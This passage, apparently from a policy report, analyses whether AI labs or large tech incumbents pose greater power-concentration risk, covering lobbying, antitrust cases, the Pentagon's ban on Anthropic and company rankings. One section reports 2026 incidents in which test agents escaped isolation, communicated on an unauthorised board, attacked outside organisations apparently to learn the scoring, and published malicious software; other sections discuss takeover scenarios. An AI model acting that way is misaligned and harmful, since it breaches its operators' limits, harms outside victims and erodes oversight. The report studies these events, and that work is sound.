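Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to approve the ten-year ban. Anthropic opposed it, and Amodei argued publicly that ten years was far too long when the technology was changing so fast. He preferred a national transparency standard. Senators first rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then discussed shortening it to five years. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

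The 99 to 1 vote was the clearest defeat for the incumbents, and money can't explain it, because Anthropic spent a small fraction of what they did. Anthropic was on the winning side, but state officials from both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had all objected to the proposal too, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic caused the result.

Supporters tried again that autumn. A group linked to Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national rule, and Republican leaders looked for a way to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill but failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the companies gained the department's support in court but still lacked the national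 rule they had wanted. The two super PAC networks were still fighting over pre-emption in November 2026.

Ordinary legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which usually helps whoever wants Congress to do nothing. That protects AI companies from strict federal rules, but it also makes it hard to pass a federal law that overrides state AI laws. A company that wants to avoid regulation in every state has to win either once in Congress or separately in dozens of state capitals, and a large incumbent can afford to lobby state by state more easily than a lab can.

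### SB 813 and private inspectors

SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would have the state license private organisations to inspect and certify AI models. The first version would have given a developer with a certificate a legal defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage that its model had caused. The bill didn't become law that year. OpenAI and Anthropic have backed it.

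Specialist inspectors could update their standards faster than a legislature, and developers would have a reason to submit to inspection. But developers would want a certificate most if it protected them in court, and an inspector that depended on their fees might be reluctant to refuse one. If a few large companies paid most of the fees, they could favour whichever inspector was easiest to satisfy. Who pays the inspectors and how much protection a certificate gives will determine whether the scheme makes models safer or mainly makes developers harder to sue.

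### Do labs support rules to hold back smaller rivals?

Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the rules that should restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Complying with a rule can cost a small company nearly as much as it costs a large one. If compliance costs $2 million a year, it takes up 0.02% of a lab's $10 billion revenue but 10% of a start-up's $20 million.

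In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. His reply is a good one for SB 53, because a compliance cost of $2 million would be only 0.4% of revenue for a company at that threshold.

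Anthropic could still be accused of using SB 53 to hold back its larger competitors. It was already publishing safety plans before the law required them, so complying took little extra work, and the law may have put more pressure on large companies that published less. But those companies include Meta and Musk's xAI, which can easily afford to comply. If Anthropic was trying to hold anyone back, they are more plausible targets than start-ups.

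OpenAI's record is also ambiguous evidence of capture. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI was far ahead at the time, so a licensing requirement would have protected its lead. By 2025 it had close competitors and wanted relief from state rules. A self-interested company could have taken both positions, but so could one that sincerely preferred national rules and worried about dozens of conflicting state laws.

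OpenAI's more recent lobbying is just as ambiguous. According to Infobae, its filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Labs might need this protection to warn one another about a dangerous capability or to agree on a slower pace. They could also use it to coordinate against newer rivals.

A company's support for a law is weak evidence of its motive because sincere and selfish companies may both have reason to support it. Suppose a sincere lab would support a certain safety bill 90% of the time, and a lab that wanted to burden its rivals would support it 80% of the time. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance that the lab is sincere only from 50% to 53% after learning that it supported the bill. Opposition is also weak evidence, since a company may oppose a badly written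 rule on principle or a good one to save money.

Leaders can also have both motives, and a law's effects don't depend on why a company supported it. A lab's support for a law would be stronger evidence of its motive if the law burdened the lab heavily and spared its smaller rivals. One example would be a law requiring the largest developers to undergo audits by inspectors they neither choose nor pay.

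## How far have regulators and governments restrained these companies?

American courts have found that Microsoft and Google broke competition law, and the European Union has repeatedly fined Google, but no authority has made any of the four incumbents sell a major business. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced little competition enforcement. The harshest government action against a lab came in 2026, when the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude.

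### The main competition cases

The table covers lawsuits in the United States and decisions under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest online platforms. The European Commission enforces these rules without having to prove that a company abused a monopoly.

| Case | Complaint or opening | Judgment or decision | Remedy | Years to remedy | Status in late 2026 |
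|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000, partly upheld June 2001 | November 2002 | 4.5 | Ended in 2011 |
| United States v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | 4.9 | Appeals due for argument in January 2027 |
| United States v. Google (advertising) | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | 3.6 | Government appeal possible |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | None after 4.9 | Appeal due for argument in January 2027 |
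| FTC v. Amazon (online retail) | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | At least 3.5 | Trial due on 29 March 2027 |
| DMA: Meta's use of personal data | March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million fine and order to comply | 1.1 | Meta offered users a new choice from January 2026 |
| DMA: Google Search and Google Play | March 2024 | July 2026 | €890 million in fines and orders to comply | 2.3 | Talks on compliance |
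| DMA: Android and search data | January 2026 | July 2026 | Detailed instructions | 0.5 | Google appealing |

The appeal dates come from Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, and Amazon's trial date from Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. In a newer lawsuit, the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon in August 2026 of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

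Google kept both businesses that the Justice Department most wanted it to sell. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta declined to order a sale of the Chrome browser. He ordered Google to give rivals search data and results, and he banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app. But he let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, which the states want the appeals court to forbid (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema let Google keep AdX, its advertising exchange, but barred it from tying AdX to the software it sells to publishers. A monitor with access to Google's staff and source code will oversee compliance for six years (National Law Review, *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*). Google is appealing the search ruling, and by October 2026 Mehta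 was worried about delays in preparing his remedies (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

### Can competition law act before AI changes a market?

The three American cases that produced a remedy took an average of 4.3 years to reach one. That is far too slow to save a competitor in AI. Suppose Tarnfield, the invented cloud company, illegally cut off the rival lab Pell, which had enough cash for 18 months. A remedy that took the average time would arrive nearly three years after Pell had closed. The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities changed hands nine times during the Google advertising case.

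Delay can also decide a case. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled, TikTok had become a major competitor, and he held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, regardless of whether it had one earlier. Meta is defending that reasoning on appeal (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). If it stands, a company in a fast-changing market benefits from delaying its case. The ruling may still be correct, since there is little point in breaking up a monopoly that competitors have already ended.

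A slow antitrust case can sometimes help restrain a company in the next market. The Justice Department sued Google over search two years before ChatGPT existed, yet Judge Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's AI assistant, Gemini. This was partly luck, because the judge might not have considered AI assistants if AI had developed two years later.

The European Commission acted much faster on Android. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must open the system to competing AI assistants, and it finished in July. The Commission had found that rivals couldn't properly use voice activation or get permission to act inside other apps, while Gemini could, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The Commission also told Google to share search data with AI services that include online search. It could move in six months because it had already placed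 Google under the DMA in 2023 and only had to specify existing duties. But Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both sets of instructions and to grant interim relief, so rivals may wait years for a final ruling.

Interim orders can be faster still. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would have kept rival general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp from January 2026. In December, before the terms took full effect, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend them, without having to finish its investigation first. OpenAI's longest recent leads at the frontier lasted six to seven months. An authority can act within that time by using interim orders or rules set in advance, but not by relying on an ordinary American lawsuit.

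### Lawbreakers or closely watched companies?

Google's record supports the view that incumbents break rules and have the money to outlast regulators. The European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in July 2018 for using Android to protect its search engine. According to Dir.bg's list of the EU's largest fines on technology companies, a court cut the fine slightly in 2022, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal only in July 2026, after smartphone makers and competing search engines had waited eight years for a final ruling.

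Fines also look small beside an incumbent's revenue. Alphabet's revenue was just over $400 billion in 2025, so the €890 million it owes under the DMA is roughly one day's sales. But if a company continues to disobey, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily worldwide revenue, according to Späthling in *EU macht Ernst*. For Alphabet that would be at most about $55 million a day, or $20 billion a year.

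American authorities have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies (Koenig, 2026, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). They also failed with Microsoft, when an appeals court overturned a break-up order in 2001. That decision still makes break-ups difficult, because the government must show a significant causal connection between a company's illegal conduct and its monopoly. In the Google case, Judge Brinkema also concluded that selling the company's ad exchange, AdX, would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" (quoted in National Law Review, *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*). Google had combined AdX with its publisher software in 2018. A company can therefore become harder to break up by combining its products, even when it does so for ordinary business reasons. An AI assistant built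 into a search page, a phone and an office suite might be even harder to separate.

The same cases also offer some reassurance. Google's lawyers have to defend its contracts in public, and a monitor will be able to read some of its source code. No lab has faced anything comparable under competition law. Microsoft operated under court supervision for almost nine years, and some historians of the industry think this made it more cautious about crushing young companies such as Google, though nobody can know how it would have acted without the lawsuit. Some accusations also haven't been proven in court, since Meta won its case and Amazon hasn't yet had its main trial.

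Regulators have been able to change what incumbents do with particular products, but not what those companies own. These product rules help when a company hides a competitor's assistant in a phone's settings. They are much less useful when a company is entrenched because customers can't leave, since it keeps its data centres, users and profits while it complies.

European enforcement also depends partly on Washington. The Commission imposed the €890 million in fines despite looming American tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Even so, a friendly president can give an American company political protection that a court would not.

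The labs' shorter list of cases doesn't show that they are more law-abiding, because they have had less time to break competition law and, until recently, too little market power for it to matter. If every company with a dominant product lost a major case about once a decade on average, at random, about two in three would still have a clean record after four years, which is ChatGPT's age. The labs have already run into trouble in other areas of law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

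### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic later held a $200 million contract and became the first frontier developer to put models on the department's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

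In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court record, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on military AI. The department argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own conditions to military decisions. Anthropic didn't want its model used for two purposes it considered dangerous, even if they were lawful. A citizen could reasonably dislike both positions, since one leaves surveillance policy to officials and the other leaves part of it to a company nobody elected.

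On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

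Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or other subversion | Sabotage or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
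| Early ruling | March: ban suspended | April: ban left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |

In California, Judge Rita Lin thought the government's explanation didn't fit its actions. She wrote in March that if it was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and permanently blocked the Section 3252 designation. She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

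The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile refused to suspend the ban under the Supply Chain Security Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. The majority considered Anthropic's training of its models to refuse certain tasks a way of manipulating the product. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they said the statute concerned "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

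Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive or hostile because it followed words such as "sabotage" in the statute. Otherwise, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. According to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates might also count as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading.

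On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

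### How much leverage does a state have over a lab?

Losing the department as a customer did Anthropic little financial harm. The whole $200 million contract equalled about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The judges were sceptical of Anthropic's claim that the label had damaged it, because its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time of the September ruling.

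The ban on all business with defence contractors was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors. If they had obeyed the ban as Hegseth announced it, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power and the sales it makes through them, which are nearly half its total. The government could therefore threaten the lab's existence through its suppliers without owning a share in it or passing a law. A federal judge who acted within a month protected Anthropic, as did suppliers with good commercial reasons to keep it as a customer.

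A diversified incumbent would be harder to threaten this way because it has its own data centres and older businesses. It has more government contracts to lose, but the government also depends more on its products. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it had other frontier models to choose from. Removing Microsoft's software from every office and base would take much longer and disrupt far more work. In 2026 the American government could still switch away from a leading lab, unlike the governments that came to depend on the fictional company Corvane.

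This is more reassuring about companies than about governments. Some of the scenarios for a sudden seizure of power begin with a head of state who wants AI that follows any order. A president who could remove every supplier that set limits would be left with only suppliers that set none. But the D.C. Circuit's concern also had some basis, because a developer that can train restrictions into an army's AI could, in principle, train in other things, including secret loyalties. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once the department was running it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on the company's control of training and future updates.

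Excluding a supplier is also a crude way to address that concern. Independent inspectors could have checked both the military version of Claude and the models that replaced it for hidden restrictions. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for cutting ties completely over a slower review of how each system used Claude.

### What can governments do to the labs now?

The European Commission has the broadest powers written specifically for AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under these rules, developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up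 to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules apply to both incumbents and labs. A 3% fine might hurt a lab more, because labs have no advertising profits to pay it from. But even if the Commission took a model off the European market, the developer could still use it internally.

In the United States, the FTC has begun to look at AI safety. Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026). The FTC can compel companies to hand over internal documents, as it did for its study of cloud partnerships, and it can sue companies that deceive their customers, which could include a lab that advertised safeguards it didn't have. But it has no general power to license AI models or to decide which ones are too capable, so a lab that honestly disclosed a dangerous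 model might face no penalty.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026). An auditor could still be valuable if it published its findings, since a company that had signed in front of the president would find it awkward to dismiss the auditor. But awkwardness would be unlikely to stop a company that was seriously planning to take power.

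American officials can act much faster with trade and security powers than with competition law. The government got Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, while the average competition remedy took more than four years. Security powers are fast partly because officials don't have to prove their case before they act. That speed could help them stop a dangerous model, but it also makes the powers easier to use against a company that has merely annoyed the government.

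### The 2026 break-ins as evidence about control

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were involved. These incidents are evidence about how well companies control their systems and how soon they tell others when that control fails, but they don't show that any company's leaders were seeking power.

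The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

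OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). OpenAI published a detailed account in August, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the same day.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

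These failures make a successful plot by a company's leader look somewhat less likely in the near term, because the leader couldn't rely on agents to keep the plot secret if the company can't even keep them inside a test. They also show how much governments depend on what companies choose to report. If an agent breaks into another company with good security staff, that company will probably complain, as Hugging Face did. But if a model did something equally unauthorised inside its own developer's data centre, there would be no outside victim to report it.

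Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare labs with incumbents. A company that had ten incidents and disclosed half of them would look the same as one that had five and disclosed them all. OpenAI and Anthropic showed openness by publishing detailed accounts of their failures, but they did so only after their agents had harmed outsiders. An inspector with a legal right to see internal test records could find out how many incidents each company really had.

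## How should owning several layers change published rankings?

Published rankings of AI companies mostly measure influence or safety practices rather than the danger that a company will gain power nobody can check. Some also make it hard to compare labs with incumbents, because they put both in one category or split one incumbent into several entries. Owning more layers usually makes a company more dangerous, but how much more depends on how it might gain power, so a ranking shouldn't simply add points for each layer.

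### What did CFR ask its experts?

Between 30 April and 16 June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed its members and a global network of foreign-policy institutes. Brandt and Segal reported in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that nearly 70% of respondents expected frontier labs to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actors.

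CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire offered "Frontier AI labs and large technology firms" as a single answer, so this result doesn't show whether respondents expected labs or incumbents to gain more. Someone who expected Alphabet to gain far more than OpenAI had to give the same answer as someone who expected the opposite. The other options were armed groups, civil society, criminal networks and "other". The result shows only that most respondents expected technology companies, including AI labs, to gain more than those groups.

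The question was also about gains in leverage, and the actor that gains the most may not end up with the most. If the incumbents' leverage rose from 50 to 60 on some scale while the labs' rose from 10 to 30, the labs would gain twice as much but still have half as much. The questionnaire defined leverage as independent economic, political or military power relative to states.

About 240 people reached that part of the survey, so roughly 165 chose the combined answer. The respondents know a lot about international relations, but only 39% of those who rated themselves said they were familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations and don't claim that these represent the wider population. Agreement among 70% of experts also doesn't mean that the outcome has a 70%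 chance of happening.

The respondents may have had different companies in mind. On a sliding scale, 46% leaned towards a world in 2035 where only two or three actors can build frontier models, and 54% leaned towards one with dozens. The owner of a leading model has something scarce in the first world, but in the second, models are easier to replace, and the owners of data centres and popular devices may have more leverage. Of respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group.

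CFR could make the question useful for this comparison by listing labs and diversified companies separately and asking which will have the most leverage as well as which will gain the most.

### Scenarios and forecasts that don't name companies

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) is closer to the subject, but it rates scenarios instead of companies. It gives each scenario separate scores from 1 to 10 for plausibility and severity. A severity of 10 means the scenario would certainly cause an existential catastrophe, which Martin defines as an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential.

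Two of the scenarios are about companies that become too powerful.

| Scenario | What the invented company does | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic Monopoly | AdvanTech uses its early lead in AI to buy or stifle competitors, shape regulation and manipulate public opinion | 6 | 3 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | AlphaBrain secretly builds a superintelligent AI, makes governments depend on it, disables the forces that resist and becomes a world government | 3 | 4 |

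AdvanTech's story resembles gradual entrenchment, while AlphaBrain's is closer to a sudden seizure of power. Martin considered AdvanTech's monopoly more plausible, partly because it continues existing trends. He thought the main obstacle to AlphaBrain's plan was that a technology company would have to be willing to carry it out.

Neither invented company is clearly a lab or an incumbent. Both became powerful through AI, and AlphaBrain then expanded into automated factories and other industries. Martin lists large corporations among the rivals that safety-conscious labs should worry about, along with authoritarian governments and terrorist groups, but doesn't separate one kind of corporation from another. He says that a closer look at the actual leading companies would improve his rating of the monopoly scenario, and he suggests what to look for:

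- an unprecedented ability to avoid oversight
- profits so large that executives stop seeing the consequences of what they do
- leaders who fall under the influence of their own persuasion tools
- leaders who are incompetent, callous or afraid of being overtaken

Owning several layers could help a company avoid oversight and make enormous profits. But much of Martin's list concerns the judgement of the people in charge, and we can learn little about that from how many layers a company owns.

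Martin describes his scores as initial intuitions, and a plausibility of 6 doesn't mean a 60% chance. The risks therefore can't be reliably compared by multiplying the scores, which would give 18 for the monopoly and 12 for AlphaBrain. He also warns against assuming that, because the monopoly looks like business as usual, it is more likely than not. His scores depend on the assumption that AI develops over years and mostly does what its owners want.

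Some forecasters give actual probabilities, but for outcomes rather than for the companies that might cause them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of experts conducted in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That figure doesn't measure the chance that a company takes over, because a president could end a democracy without any company's help, and a country whose government obeyed a company like Corvane might still hold free elections and count as a democracy.

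Anyone who publishes a ranking has to state how fast they assume AI will improve, because estimates of risk can depend on it. In the same forecasts, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Power concentration is a different outcome, but its probability may be just as sensitive to the pace of progress, especially for a sudden seizure of control.

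### What does a safety grade measure?

The best-known ranking of individual AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table gives some of the results. Overall scores use the American university scale, where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

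| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The two labs came first and second, but this is weak evidence that labs are the safer kind of company. The experts didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, and the two incumbents they did grade, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta, got very different results. Musk's group, which fits neither class, did worse than both incumbents.

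A good grade shows that a company takes more precautions than others, but not that it has little power or that its leaders don't want more. Mistral, a French developer of models that anyone can download, came last, but it is far smaller than Alphabet and gives away much of what someone plotting to seize power would need to keep exclusive. If the leaders of both companies wanted to rule the world, Alphabet's would have a much better chance, despite DeepMind's higher grade.

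Disclosure also affects the grades. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and the experts relied partly on a survey of the companies. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach. A secretive company may deserve a lower grade because outsiders can't check its claims, but secrecy doesn't prove that it is planning anything.

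Some safety work could help someone seize power. A chief executive attempting this would need AI that follows instructions reliably and keeps them secret. Research that makes models more controllable reduces the risk of accidents, but it also makes them better tools for whoever controls them. Security that stops thieves from stealing a model may also stop journalists from learning what it can do. These measures reduce the risk of a takeover by the company itself only if someone outside the leader's circle can check whose instructions the model follows.

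The index can reasonably leave corporate power out, since the institute set out to assess how responsibly companies develop AI. Alphabet's ownership of chips and Android shouldn't lower Google DeepMind's safety grade either. Buying a data centre doesn't weaken a company's precautions, but it does increase the damage the company could do if they failed or its leaders abandoned them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had replaced them.

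The details behind the governance grades are more useful for this comparison than the overall grades. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI prevent its leaders from overruling the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess a model's risks before using it widely inside the company. The institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. It also criticised Meta for suppressing dissent and enforcing an agreement that stops a person from criticising the company. These details bear on whether anyone could notice and stop a leader who was misusing AI, so they belong in an assessment of power-seeking. A grade for labelling AI-generated images is mostly irrelevant to that assessment.

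### Three ways to merge one company's entries

The Actor Power Scorecard in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about AI and other long-term risks, illustrates a different problem, which is how to treat a company that owns several layers. Its scores are subjective and rate how influential an actor is, not whether it will misuse that influence, so they are not evidence about which company is most dangerous.

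The scorecard has one entry for OpenAI, scored 3.60; two for Alphabet, scored 3.60 and 3.20; and three for Microsoft, scored 3.20, 3.60 and 3.20. Comparing whole companies requires merging each company's entries, and the ranking depends on the rule used to merge them. Each score combines a probability with a magnitude. At a magnitude of 4, a score of 3.60 implies a probability of 90%, and 3.20 implies 80%.

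| Rule | OpenAI | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest entry | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Add the entries | 3.60 | 6.80 | 10.00 |
| Treat the probabilities as independent | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.98 |

Scoring each company by its highest entry leaves all three tied. This rule never counts the same power more than once, but it gives no credit for a company's other layers. Alphabet would keep its score even if it gave away everything covered by its lower entry. The rule also ignores how layers support each other. A company with a frontier model and its own data centres can keep the model running after a dispute with any cloud provider, which it couldn't do with the model alone.

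Adding the entries puts Microsoft far ahead at 10.00, but that total is impossible because, at a magnitude of 4, it would imply a probability of 250%. The sum counts the same money, leaders and customers again for each entry. It also depends on how many entries the scorecard gives the company. If Longterm Wiki split OpenAI into a research business and a consumer business and gave each one 3.60, OpenAI's total would double to 7.20 even though the company hadn't changed.

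Treating the probabilities as independent avoids impossible totals. For Alphabet, the chance that neither entry is influential is 10% × 20%, or 2%, so the chance that at least one is influential is 98%. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.92. For Microsoft, the chance that none of the three entries is influential is 20% × 10% × 20%, or 0.4%, and the same calculation gives 3.98.

But the entries aren't independent. A fall in demand for AI would hurt both a company's models and its cloud business, and both answer to the same chief executive and regulators. If Alphabet's two entries succeeded or failed together as often as their probabilities allow, the chance of at least one success would be only 90%, and the merged score would be 3.60. The entries are probably partly correlated, so a score between 3.60 and 3.92 would be more sensible than either extreme. Even that range is based on a magnitude of 4 however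 many layers succeed, although a company that succeeded in all of them would surely have more influence than one that succeeded in only one.

Microsoft ranks above Alphabet whether the scores for each company's entries are added or combined as if they were independent, because Microsoft has an extra entry. Yet of the two, only Alphabet is well established in every layer. These rankings therefore partly reflect how the scorecard divides companies into entries.

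It is better to decide which businesses belong to one actor and then make a new estimate of that actor's chances of concentrating power. No formula can calculate the right answer from separate scores for each layer, because those scores don't measure how the layers work together.

### Scoring each route separately

A ranking of dangerous companies should cover both the chance that a company gains lasting power and how bad that would be. For each route, this can take the form of one multiplication:

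risk = chance of opportunity × chance of attempt × chance of success × severity

The company's total risk is the sum of its risks from sudden seizure and gradual entrenchment. Each chance is conditional on the previous step having happened, so the chance of success is the chance that an attempt, if made, would succeed.

A company has an opportunity when its position could let its leaders escape outside control, such as when it has a long lead at the frontier or customers who can't leave. The leaders make an attempt when they use that position to resist the people who are supposed to check them, even if they don't plan to rule anybody. Corvane, the fictional supplier of government software, made its attempt when it first warned ministers that pensions might stop. An attempt succeeds if others can't undo the result.

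Extra layers and outside scrutiny affect these terms differently.

| Term | What extra layers do | What scrutiny does |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity for sudden seizure | Chips and cloud raise it, because the company can run a secret model without a supplier noticing; a popular app adds little | Lowers it if inspectors can see unreleased models |
| Opportunity for gradual entrenchment | Usually raise it, because defaults, bundling and control of rivals' computing power make the company harder to replace | Lowers it if regulators keep switching easy |
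| Attempt | Could raise or lower it, since leaders have more power to use but also older businesses to lose | Lowers it if leaders expect directors, staff or courts to find out |
| Success | Raise it, because outsiders have fewer ways to cut the company off | Lowers it if somebody can act before the result becomes permanent |
| Severity | May raise it, because the company controls more of what people need | May lower it if some independent institutions survive |

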